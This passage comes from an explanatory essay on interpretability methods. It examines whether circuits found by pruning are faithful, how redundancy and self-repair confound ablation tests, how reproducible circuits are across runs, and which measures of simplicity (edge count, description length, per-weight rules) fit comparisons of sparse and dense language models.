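In the full model, P and Q always cancel, so the output favours neither word. If the search deletes Q, node P alone solves the nonsense task. Drori didn't establish that the 30-node circuit works this way, but the example shows how deletion can create a behaviour that the full model lacks.

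The search can also delete nodes that the model uses, if their effects cancel. If one node adds 3 to the right answer's score and another subtracts 3, deleting either alone would shift the output by 3, but deleting both leaves it unchanged and makes the circuit two nodes smaller. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) argues that both parts of such a pair should count as important, since the model's output depends on each. If the two cancel only on the prompts used in the search, the circuit's output will differ from the model's on other prompts, though one could argue that a pair that always cancels has no effect worth explaining.

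A commenter on Drori's post reported similar problems when pruning graphs made from decomposed model weights. The commenter said that a search that can zero or mean-ablate many nodes in a very large graph can produce almost any result with very few nodes, by choosing deletions that cancel in the right way. This is plausible because each additional node doubles the number of subsets the search can choose from.

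Sometimes a circuit's score shows that the deleted neurons affected the model's output. In their activation-sparse model, Korznikov and colleagues divide the probability that a circuit gives to the predicted word by the probability that the full model gives to it. This ratio can exceed 1 when the deleted neurons were, on balance, suppressing the word. A search that rewards only correct answers counts this as an improvement, even though the circuit has lost the suppression that the full model performs.

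### Masks on random weights

Drori was suspicious of the pruning method partly because of earlier work on image recognition. Researchers had found that a network with random, untrained weights could perform well if they only chose which weights to keep, a selection called a mask. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, some masked networks reached about 80 percent accuracy. Since the weights were never trained on digits, the ability must have come from the choice of mask.

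One commenter asked whether this was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network with random weights contains small subnetworks that can match the full network's accuracy if trained by themselves. Drori replied that a "winning ticket" is a good starting point that still has to learn the task through training, whereas the mask experiments keep the weights fixed and only select which parts of the network to keep. The commenter accepted the correction.

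The commenter also made an argument that doesn't depend on the name. Someone who searches through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but that doesn't mean the shape of an ordinary screw has nothing to do with its purpose. This is a fair point. The random-weight results show that a search can find working circuits even in untrained weights, so a working circuit by itself is weak evidence of what the model computes, but they don't show that circuits in trained models are accidental. The masks in those experiments also switched individual weights on and off, which gives a search far more freedom than switching whole nodes. A useful control would be to run the same node search on a sparse model with its weights shuffled and measure how much larger the circuits become.

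### Stricter tests

The commenter who described cancelling deletions also proposed a remedy. The researcher first chooses which nodes to keep. A second, adversarial optimisation then chooses which of the other nodes to ablate and which to leave running, to maximise the loss. The circuit passes only if it still works with those nodes ablated.

In the example with P and Q, a circuit that keeps only P would fail, because the adversary would leave Q running and the preference would return to zero. The adversary can also restore enough of the rest of the stream to undo the amplification from normalization, so the commenter argues that researchers don't need to freeze anything. A simpler version ablates random subsets instead of the worst ones.

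Bushnaq and colleagues use both versions to train a decomposition of a small language model. They split its weight matrices into simple pieces and estimate which pieces matter at each position in a text. Removing the other pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, should then leave the output unchanged. On average, about 205 of the roughly 10,000 active pieces matter at each position.

Randomly ablating some of the unimportant pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, while ablating all of them raised it to 2.94. Random ablation tests many combinations, but it leaves more of the model running on average. Adversarial ablation is a much harsher test, and how harsh depends on how long the adversary searches.

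| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. So even a decomposition trained against an adversary breaks down when the adversary gets enough steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable. The commenter likewise warns that an unrestricted adversary can break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, and suggests requiring it to use the same set of ablations for every prompt in a batch. When researchers use this test on circuits, the measured size will depend on how strong an adversary they choose.

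Causal scrubbing, the 2022 method from the previous section, tests the explanation of a circuit as well as its list of nodes. For instance, if a neuron supposedly only detects whether a variable holds a string, researchers should be able to replace its activation with its activation for any other string variable without affecting performance. The model must also still work when the supposedly irrelevant nodes take their activations from other texts.

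Mean ablation is a weaker test of the irrelevant nodes because it replaces each one with a single value. Gao and colleagues report that in early experiments the stricter test of these nodes was much harder to satisfy, even by itself. In their circuits, swapping supposedly equivalent values works for some tasks but not others.

Drori thinks causal scrubbing may be too strict, and a simple calculation shows how it could be. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant nodes each add a small amount to the answer, typically 0.1 in either direction. If researchers fix each node at its average, together they add a constant. If researchers instead draw each node's value from a different text, the contributions add up to a typical error of about 3.2 (0.1 times the square root of 1,000), which is larger than a preference of 2. In the intact model, the contributions all come from the same text and may largely offset one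 another. A correct account of the main mechanism could therefore fail the test because of noise that doesn't occur in the intact model.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is imperfect and that full confidence will require some variant of causal scrubbing, but they argue that the loss is "not so bad". Although mean ablation can push the model into states it would never reach on real text, they expect such states to harm performance much more often than help it. They therefore think mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look more interpretable than they are.

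That argument is reasonable for ablations chosen at random, but a pruning search compares a great many masks and keeps the ones that perform best. If unnatural states help in only a few cases, the search will tend to find those cases. For example, the search found Drori's nonsense circuit even though nobody would expect that mask to work.

### What the critique leaves standing

The failures Drori found come from a modified version of the method. Gao and colleagues use mean ablation, whereas Drori switched to zero ablation early on because it usually gave smaller circuits, though another commenter generally found the opposite. Drori later concluded that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but they would have had about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Drori's models also had only two layers. The experiments show that such failures are possible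 with this kind of search, but not how often the published circuits of Gao and colleagues fail in the same ways.

At least one of those published circuits has better support, because the account of bracket counting correctly predicted mistakes by the full model. Researchers have to run checks like this on each circuit, however few nodes it has.

The problem also occurs in models that aren't sparse. Miller and colleagues retested three published circuits in such models and found that two, including the one for indirect object identification, were much less faithful than originally reported.

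Drori says explicitly that the results show a problem with the pruning algorithm and have little bearing on whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. The argument for sparse weights doesn't depend entirely on pruning. *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, an essay from the team behind the sparse models, presents sparse weights as a straightforward way to guarantee that a model's parts interact sparsely, with no leftover connections that exist only because features interfere with one another. The weights have this property regardless of what any later search for circuits finds.

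*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* provides further evidence without using a circuit search. It compared one of Drori's sparse models with its dense counterpart, and the share of weights with a reliable rule was about six times as large in the sparse model. In the two sparse models it covers, roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had such a rule. The method doesn't measure circuit size, but it removes one weight at a time and leaves the rest of the model running, so a search can't combine thousands of deletions that cancel out, and normalization causes little amplification.

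Drori proposed finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm to optimise for it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the sixteenfold comparison in this way. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, come close in some respects. They trained dense and weight-sparse versions of a transformer to predict steps in formal proofs, and they argue that preserving a behaviour doesn't single out one circuit as its mechanism. In a sparse model, they ablated the nodes that appeared only in the circuits for proofs combining several rules. Accuracy fell on those proofs but mostly held up on the corresponding single-rule proofs. This is more specific than an ordinary test of necessity because it links the nodes to one kind of problem.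 But they still chose their most compact circuits mainly by whether the pruned model gave the right answer.

A stricter test would almost certainly make the circuits of sparse models larger, as freezing the normalization did. Sparse models would keep their sixteenfold advantage if the dense models' circuits grew by the same factor. But the advantage would shrink if circuits with very few nodes benefit most from amplification, because the sparse models' circuits would then grow by a larger factor.

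## Whether a behaviour has one circuit or many

Drori repeated one search 100 times on the same weight-sparse model. Many of the resulting circuits followed a rule that the model mostly doesn't use, and extra prompts revealed the mismatch. The third premise, that the model and not the search determines the subgraph, is harder to defend when several different circuits pass every test. If those circuits also differ in size, the tests give no reason to report one size rather than another.

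### Two paths, either of which is enough

Take the earlier toy network for the pronoun task, but drop head C and make one of the two backup paths longer. The short path runs N→A→O and the long one N→B→D→O. As before, N is 1 for Rita and 0 for Leo, and the nodes along each path copy the value they receive. The score for "she" is now

4 · min(1, A + D)

| Edges | Count | Score with only these edges | Score without them |
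|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Long path | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both paths | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Either path alone is sufficient, so neither is necessary. A greedy search such as ACDC again drops whichever path it tests first, so it keeps either two or three edges depending on the order. A search for the fewest edges would always return the two-edge path, even though the intact model runs both paths on every prompt.

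The result depends on whether researchers remove nodes or restore them. Removing any single node except N and O changes nothing. But if researchers start from the Leo run and restore the Rita value of A, B or D, the score rises from 0 to 4. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a general pattern in which restoring parts finds all the members of a parallel arrangement, while removing parts works better on a chain in which every member is needed.

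### Every circuit in a tiny network

In a small enough network, researchers can test every subgraph instead of searching for a circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They had trained it to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each subgraph as its own network, and 85 of them got every validation example right.

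They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate formulas and looking for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. They tested each match by swapping those values between runs and comparing the network's output with the formula's prediction. Both formulas passed perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether, so the test did not settle which formula the network used or where.

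The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, counting only circuits that omit more than 30 percent of the components. Training one network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, up to about four gates, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. Méloux and colleagues also report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they question why an entirely different explanation should be rejected for having one more node.

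XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so they place few constraints on a circuit. A language task with thousands of varied prompts would rule out many of the alternatives. The same researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each. Their results show that the usual tests can fail to pick out one explanation, but not how badly the tests fail in a language model.

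### Backup heads and leftover probability

The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are a natural case of redundancy. On indirect object identification, three "name mover" heads normally copy the right name to the output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) compares what each later head contributes before and after researchers ablate those three. Two kinds of head make up for the loss. Backup heads attend more to the right name, which raises its score. Negative heads lower the score of any name they attend to, so they help by attending less to the right one.

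This self-repair isn't limited to one task. Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the score of the right token, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.8. Later parts of the model have then made up the other 1.2. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this in Pythia-1b on a million tokens of its training data. For each head, it uses the 2 percent of tokens where that head's direct effect is largest. It finds that many heads in later layers are partly repaired in this way.

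A circuit can be sufficient but not necessary in two different situations. In the toy network, both paths always run, so a circuit with one path leaves out half of what the model does. But a circuit that leaves out a dormant backup head can still describe the intact model correctly. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure what each part contributes before they ablate anything.

Making a model's activations sparse doesn't remove the redundancy. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether their small circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The table gives the predicted word's probability as a share of its probability in the full model.

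| Predicted word | Neurons in circuit | Circuit alone | Circuit ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| cry | 15 | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| eat | 11 | 95.6% | 19.8% |
| treasure | 12 | 95.4% | 60.6% |
| mirror | 3 | 96.1% | 90.5% |

For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but the model can predict it almost as well without them. Ablating a circuit of 20 neurons still leaves 62.5 percent of the probability, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to redundant pathways. The attention heads keep running whether the circuit is isolated or ablated, so some of the remaining probability may come from them rather than from other neurons. Either way, the smallest circuit in their set reveals the least about what its prediction depends on. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the 16 circuits kept at least 95 percent of the probability, but ablation cut it to a fifth or less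 in only 11.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the third premise in ordinary language models, using the copying task described earlier (A B C D … A B C, then D). The rule is the same for any words, so if the model determines the circuit, changing the words should make little difference to the circuit.

They sorted words into four bands by frequency in Pythia's training data. The rarest band is centred on about 2 occurrences per million tokens, and the most common on 100. They used only lowercase words and gave every band the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition, the control, mixed all four bands in their natural proportions. For each condition, they drew three new sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each set in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits. They used the same pruning threshold for all conditions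 within each model, so the threshold can't explain differences between bands.

The circuits pass the usual checks. Each one outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Removing the circuit and keeping everything else left accuracy at zero in 69 cases and at or below 0.44 percent in the other six.

In the next table, overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two circuits combined, so identical circuits have an overlap of 1.

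| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the gap is statistically reliable in every model. But most of the difference also appears between runs on the same band. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27 percent of edges appear in all three such runs. The accuracy columns also show little specialisation, since a circuit from one band works almost as well on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization". A researcher who extracted only one circuit per band could easily conclude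 that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms.

Another test starts with the edges common to all five conditions and adds edges from one band's circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. The paper describes the added edges as unique to one band, but the gain equals the whole difference in accuracy between the common edges and the full circuit, and in a separate analysis in the same paper, edges unique to one band contribute almost nothing. The test therefore seems to repeat what the table already reports, which is how each full circuit performs on the other bands.

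Pythia-1.4b is an exception that doesn't show in the averages. Its circuits from the two more common word bands scored 72 percent on the two rarer bands, while circuits from the rarer bands scored 92 percent on the more common ones. Rare words are harder for every circuit in this model, but even so, the circuits extracted from them averaged 83 percent on their own bands, about 11 points higher than the circuits from common words scored there. The circuits from common words look like slightly incomplete versions of the same mechanism.

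### How interchangeable circuits can each be necessary

Even if many circuits can do the task, removing any one of them can destroy performance when they share an edge that all of them need. Suppose we add a node S to the toy network, between N and the start of both paths. The two circuits now have three and four edges, and both contain N→S. Removing either circuit also removes N→S, so the other path gets no input and the score falls to 0. N→S is necessary for the task, but it can't produce the answer by itself.

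The Pythia results fit this picture. The edges common to all five conditions were far less accurate by themselves than the full circuits, especially in Pythia-1.4b. Edges in at least three of the five conditions did as well as the full circuits in every model above 70 million parameters, closing at least 99 percent of the gap. Accuracy after removal was near zero, so no complete alternative route lies wholly outside any of these circuits, and the alternatives must share some essential parts.

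### Tests for a shared mechanism

Two circuits could give the same answers by different steps, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran an interchange test on the full model instead of the circuits. They ran the model on a prompt of rare words and on one of common words, and at one layer they copied the residual stream at the last position from the first run into the second. If the model stored the answer in different forms for different bands, later layers should have failed to use the copied vector correctly. In the four larger models, the output matched the answer to the prompt the vector came from at least 94 percent of the time for every pairing of bands. The success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

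The same swap never changed the answer in this way in the first three layers, so the test can fail. But the swap worked best in late layers, including the last layer in three of the five models, where the stream may already hold a finished answer. The results therefore support the claim that the bands end with the answer in the same form more strongly than the claim that they reach it by the same steps.

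Finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists unless the method can detect one. As a positive control, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, chosen by a cue at the start of the prompt. The model had to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the upper three layers severely impaired copying but left recall from the table intact, while ablating the MLP blocks did the reverse.

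The same search and transfer tests distinguished the two rules in all six models. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for circuits from repeated runs on the same rule, and components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The circuits also differed in size, with 73 to 91 edges for copying and 29 to 47 for the table.

This control is easier than most real cases because the two rules use different kinds of component. Two mechanisms that both ran through attention heads might be much harder to separate. ACDC also keeps or drops each edge at all token positions at once, so it would not distinguish two bands that used the same edge at different positions. The main study covers one family of models and one kind of variation in the input. A smaller repeat on subject–verb agreement gave broadly the same result, with one model, Pythia-410m, showing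 a small but reliable advantage (1.9 points) for circuits on their own band.

### The count is steadier than the contents

Circuits for the same copying rule differ in size as well as in which edges they contain. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the rarest band averaged 2,567 edges and those from the most common band averaged 2,024, a difference of 27 percent. The other models above 70 million parameters show a difference in the same direction, but the effect isn't statistically significant within any one model after correction for multiple tests, and it doesn't appear for subject–verb agreement. Even rerunning ACDC with the same data and random seed changed one agreement circuit from 88 edges to 99. A size difference of about 25 percent between two circuits is therefore poor evidence that one mechanism is simpler.

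Within a band, however, the number of edges is fairly reproducible. Its standard deviation over three runs was never more than 7 percent of the average, even where most of the edges changed. The number of edges may thus be a stable property of a model, a task and a search procedure, although the list of edges isn't. Comparisons that apply one procedure to two models are therefore still partly justified when the difference is large. The sixteenfold difference between sparse and dense models, for example, is far larger than the variation between runs.

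Changing the procedure removes that stability. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as the ACDC circuits recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the model's accuracy. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to recover half of that accuracy.

### Edges that recur

A defender of circuit analysis can accept all this and study the edges that recur. Of the edges common to all five conditions, 57 to 82 percent also appeared in all three runs, compared with about 1 percent of the edges found in only one condition. The recurring edges also fit what researchers already knew about how transformers copy sequences. One kind of head attends to the previous token, and another finds an earlier match and copies what followed it. In Pythia-1.4b, all 25 heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the answer belong to the common core.

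Edges could still recur because of how ACDC searches rather than how the model works, since ACDC produced all 75 circuits. EAP-IG's scores provide a partial check. The two methods select largely different edges, but the recurring edges rank well inside EAP-IG's cutoff for a circuit of the same size. The typical edge found in only one condition falls outside it. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend doing at least three runs and keeping only the edges that most runs select. This filters out noise but can discard a real path. If two runs on the toy network keep the short path and one keeps the long path, the majority vote keeps only the short path.

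### Compensation and redistribution

Self-repair looks much like redistribution, because in both cases parts of the model begin to do work they weren't doing before. Self-repair happens when an experimenter ablates something without changing the model's weights, and it ends when the ablation does. Redistribution is a lasting change caused by sparse training or pruning, after which the model uses different parts even when nothing is ablated. Self-repair can become redistribution if pruning permanently deletes a main head and a backup head takes over its work on every prompt.

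The circuits found in a dense model and its sparse version can differ even if the computation hasn't been redistributed, because two runs on the dense model alone may return different edges. In Pythia-1.4b, repeated runs on one band overlap by 0.385. If a pruned copy's circuits overlapped with the original's by 0.37, variation between runs might explain the difference. Showing redistribution requires an overlap clearly below that between repeated runs on the dense model, or direct measurements of what each part contributes in the two intact models.

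## What makes a mechanism simple besides its size

A circuit with 20 nodes could be harder to understand than another model's 200-node circuit for the same behaviour, even after researchers have counted the smaller circuit's parts in stated units, shown that the full model follows the same steps, and found nearly the same subgraph on every run. Which circuit is simpler depends on what "simple" means, and the word has at least four reasonable meanings here.

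### Four standards

1. Each part has one role. A person can label every node with a short phrase, and the label holds wherever the node is active.
2. A short account predicts behaviour on new inputs. This is the closest to functional interpretability, and the averaging account of bracket counting met it by predicting the model's mistakes.
3. The mechanism is separate from those of other tasks. Few of its nodes and edges serve any other behaviour, so a person can study or change it without affecting much else.
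4. The full description is short. Writing down every connection and weight takes few bits.

A mechanism can meet one standard and fail another. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, point out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate, but it is needlessly long and its parts are polysemantic. The string-closing circuit comes close to meeting the first two standards, yet its main components have 41 edges and the circuit uses only 9 of them, so it is less clearly separate. Separateness also depends on the unit, since Li and Subramani found much more of it in circuits of neurons than in circuits of heads and MLP blocks. (The next section covers sharing between circuits for different image classes.)

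A model can also improve on these standards without becoming sparser overall. *Self-Ablating Transformers* describes small language models in which only the most active neurons and attention units could pass on their output during training. Their circuits became more localized and their neurons more specialized, but the models became less sparse overall.

### Two constructed circuits

Suppose 64 neurons in one MLP block all read the same channel, which is 1 after a female name and 0 after a male one. When the channel is 1, each neuron adds 1/16 to the score for "she", for a total of 4. The circuit has 128 edges, but these two sentences describe it almost completely. We can also use them to predict, for example, that ablating 16 of the neurons should lower the score from 4 to 3.

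One neuron with 64 times the output weight would have the same effect with 2 edges. That circuit is 64 times smaller, but hardly easier to understand. Gao and colleagues merged a few redundant nodes like this by hand, and note that their pruning algorithm cannot merge nodes. It can only keep or delete each one, so it would count the copies separately.

The second circuit has three nodes, P, Q and R, and three edges between them. Its inputs are four statements about the text, *a* to *d*, each 1 if true and 0 if false.

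P = 8*a* + 4*b* + 2*c* + *d*

Q = max(0, P − 8.5)

R = P − 2Q

The model answers "yes" when R is above 5.5. R rises until P reaches 8.5 and then falls, so the answer is "yes" when P is between 6 and 11. This happens when *a* is true and *b* is false, or when *b* and *c* are true and *a* is false. Knowing only which nodes are active is not enough to work this out, because P is active in 15 of the 16 possible cases and the answer is "yes" in 6. The exact numbers also matter. If the threshold in Q were 9 instead of 8.5, the model would wrongly answer "yes" when only *a* and *b* are true.

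| | 64 copies | Three nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 64 neurons, 128 edges | 3 nodes, 3 edges |
| One role per part | yes | no, P carries four facts |
| Short account predicts new inputs | yes | only if it includes the exact numbers |
| Separate from other tasks | depends on the rest of the model | depends on the rest of the model |
| Short full description | yes, if it can say "repeat 64 times" | yes for four facts, longer for more |

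Three lines of arithmetic do predict all 16 cases of the second circuit. But P could carry ten facts in the same way. The circuit would still have three nodes, while P would take 1,024 different values and its weights would have to be accurate to roughly one part in a thousand. The channel that records list depth in the bracket circuit is a milder, real example, since its meaning depends on the size of its value.

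### Edge count is not description length

A description of a circuit must first specify which edges it contains. There are about 2.7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 9 edges from 10,000, so specifying one such choice takes about 101 bits (the base-2 logarithm of that number). Specifying 9 edges from a million takes about 161 bits.

Both figures can apply to the same circuit. Suppose a sparse model has 10,000 nonzero weights scattered over a million possible positions. Picking out the circuit's nine edges takes 101 bits given a list of the nonzero weights, but 161 bits starting from the empty grid. Naming 15 edges out of 10,000 takes about 159 bits, so the circuit with fewer edges can have the longer description.

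Describing a circuit also requires specifying its weights, which are not included in an edge count. At 16 bits each, nine weights add 144 bits, and a circuit that depends on exact magnitudes may need more precision than one whose nodes are either on or off.

Description length also depends on the language used. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a paper on learning theory, defines it relative to a chosen language. The most basic language stores every parameter with the same number of bits, so length is proportional to the number of parameters, and the 64 copies take 64 times as many bits as one. In a language that allows repetition, they take only a few more bits than one. But no language gives every model a short description, because at most 2ᵏ different models can have descriptions of *k* bits or fewer. Researchers therefore have to fix the language before comparing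 circuits, or they could choose one that favours the result they want.

Researchers also have to decide which facts belong in a mechanism's description. If the 64 copies are scattered among 3,072 neurons, listing their positions takes about 445 bits. But shuffling the neurons of an MLP block, along with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged, so the positions don't help explain how the model picks a pronoun, though they are useful to someone who wants to edit the model.

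### Minimizing description length directly

Parameter decomposition aims to find a short description of a model's computation. The method Braun and colleagues introduced splits a model's weights into components that add up to the original weights. It trains the components so that only a few are needed on any one input and each is simple, meaning it has low rank. A rank-one matrix reads one direction of its input and writes to one direction of its output, and a matrix of rank *r* is a sum of *r* rank-one matrices.

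The ideal objective is the number of bits needed to describe the components used on an input. Each costs

log₂ *C* + α · rank

where *C* is the total number of components and α is the number of bits of precision for each rank-one piece. The first term names the component and the second pays for its contents. Suppose *C* is 1,024 and α is 8, and consider two rank-one pieces that the model often uses together.

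| | Input uses both pieces | Input uses only one |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate components | 36 bits | 18 bits |
| One merged component of rank 2 | 26 bits | 26 bits |

Merging two pieces saves bits if the model uses both on more than about 44 percent of the inputs where it uses either. The objective therefore determines the boundaries between parts, whereas circuit searches usually take their nodes from the architecture. It also reduces the whole circuit of 64 copies to two pieces, because the 64 incoming weights form one rank-one matrix and the 64 outgoing weights form another.

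Braun and colleagues replaced the ideal objective with approximations that gradient descent can minimise, and tested the method only on toy models with known mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues later used a successor to this method on the 67-million-parameter language model described earlier. They fixed every piece at rank one and penalised the number of pieces that matter at each position in a text.

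A low component count per input doesn't by itself make a mechanism simple. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a fake decomposition with a separate component for each training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text alone. Each text needs only one component, the lowest possible count, but the decomposition is a lookup table and explains nothing about the model. The random and adversarial ablations described earlier rule it out because they leave some of the other components running.

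That requirement also makes the total number of pieces less arbitrary. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000. By comparison, transcoders, which are add-on networks that imitate MLP blocks with sparsely active units, used more units whenever more were available.

Rank can also fail to distinguish separate circuits. In one theoretical example, a small network contains 64 circuits, in groups of eight that share the same neurons at one end. Each group's weights add up to a rank-one matrix, so penalising only rank and count does not favour separating the eight. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in real decompositions, where one piece sometimes took part in two unrelated computations.

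They responded by adding an extra penalty on pieces that matter often. In simplified form, the penalty for a piece that matters at *n* positions is *n* · log₂(1 + *n*). For eight circuits used at 10 positions each, the total penalty would be about 277 as separate pieces and 507 as one merged piece, so it favours splitting them.

The three-node circuit would probably still look simple. P reads all four facts through a single rank-one matrix, and if the model needs P on every input, the frequency penalty gives no reason to split it. A short list of weights doesn't guarantee a short account of what happens when the model runs, because that account also has to cover how the pieces interact inside the nonlinear steps. Bushnaq and colleagues call their measure "merely a proxy" for the length of that account, and say nobody has a principled, general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

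### Describing one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests whether a short rule predicts where a single weight matters, which is closer to the first two standards. A language model writes the rule, and the test restores an ablated weight only where the rule applies. The pipeline tries about 100 candidate rules per weight and keeps the best.

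A rule can't pass just by applying to many positions. If it applied at a random 40 percent of positions, restoring the weight there would recover about 40 percent of the weight's effect, for a score of 0.4. No rule may apply to more than half of all positions, so random rules can't score much above 0.5, well below the pass mark of 0.75.

The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose best rule passed, first on the text used to write the rule and then on one new sample.

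| Model | Same text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% |
| SimpleStories, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% |
| SimpleStories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% |

The stricter test on ten new samples gave the lower rates reported earlier. The paper's abstract says 12 to 31 percent of weights in sparse models are describable, which doesn't exactly match the results of either test. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, consistent with the last column of the table.

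Changing the language model that writes the rules moved some rates by as much as 30 percentage points, but the sparse models stayed ahead with all four language models, so the ranking is more informative than the exact rates. The sparse models' scores were also more stable. Between 85 and 90 percent of the variation in scores among a sparse model's weights persisted across new samples of text, compared with 47 percent for Pythia-70m.

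Rules were more likely to work for weights in the sparse SimpleStories model than in the dense one. Rule length does not explain the difference, since the median was 162 characters for the sparse model and 164 for the dense one. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread suggests one possible reason. Under superposition, large weights can connect parts of a model that never interact on real text. These weights have no role to describe, though a count of connections may include them.

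The study also shows how much a neuron's label can leave out. One neuron in the sparse SimpleStories model looks like a detector of speech verbs, because it is most active on words such as "announced" and "whispered". It has 86 nonzero input weights. The researchers examined the 20 with the largest effects and sorted them by the words where they matter:

- six on speech verbs, which raise the neuron's activation
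- three on verbs of thinking, such as "believed", which lower it
- one on "would" and "could", which also lowers it
- seven on punctuation
- three on narrower patterns, such as the word "as"

Some of these rules fail the 0.75 threshold, so the grouping is partly a judgement. Still, the neuron's strongest activations show one role, but it has at least five kinds of input. Similarly, a neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues responds to numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

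For the first standard, the answer depends on whether the part is a neuron or a weight. Going down to weights makes each rule more specific, but a person then needs nine rules for the number neuron and perhaps 86 for the speech-verb neuron, so clear parts can still add up to a long description of the whole.

### Fewer features, but not always fewer edges

Elimadi tested whether a model with simpler representations also has smaller circuits, by continuing to train two copies of GPT-2 small on the same billion tokens. One copy trained normally. The other also trained on inputs altered by shifting each token's vector slightly in the direction that raised the loss most. Earlier research had linked this kind of adversarial training to less superposition. Afterwards, both copies still got more than 99 percent of indirect object identification (IOI) prompts right, so the comparison is between two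 models that can do the task.

Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders of the same size on both models to measure their representations. The adversarially trained model had 1,196 active features at the relevant positions in the IOI prompts, compared with 1,612 in the standard model. The autoencoders also reconstructed the adversarially trained model's activations slightly more accurately.

Elimadi then ranked edges with EAP-IG and recorded the smallest circuit that reached each level of faithfulness.

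| Faithfulness | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The model with 26 percent fewer active features needed a larger subgraph, an equal one or a much smaller one, depending on the target. The study tested only a few sizes, each roughly double the last, so a tie at 1,000 means only that both models needed between 513 and 1,000 edges. For the same reason, the measured eightfold gap at 95 percent could actually be anywhere from fourfold to sixteenfold.

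The adversarially trained model's advantage at 90 and 95 percent appeared in every version of the experiment, so it is more reliable than the standard model's lead at 70 percent. At 70 percent, one of the other adversarially trained models also needed only 512 edges, and in a second pair of models, trained on different web text, the adversarially trained one had the smaller subgraph. Elimadi also doesn't count subgraphs below 85 percent as circuits.

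Even so, the 95 percent figure depends on counting the first size that reaches the target. The adversarially trained model's circuit has a faithfulness of 0.97 with 2,000 edges, 0.92 with 4,000 and 0.98 with 8,000. If we instead counted the size from which faithfulness stays above 95 percent, the gap would be twofold, with 8,000 edges against 16,000. The fourfold gap at 90 percent doesn't depend on this choice.

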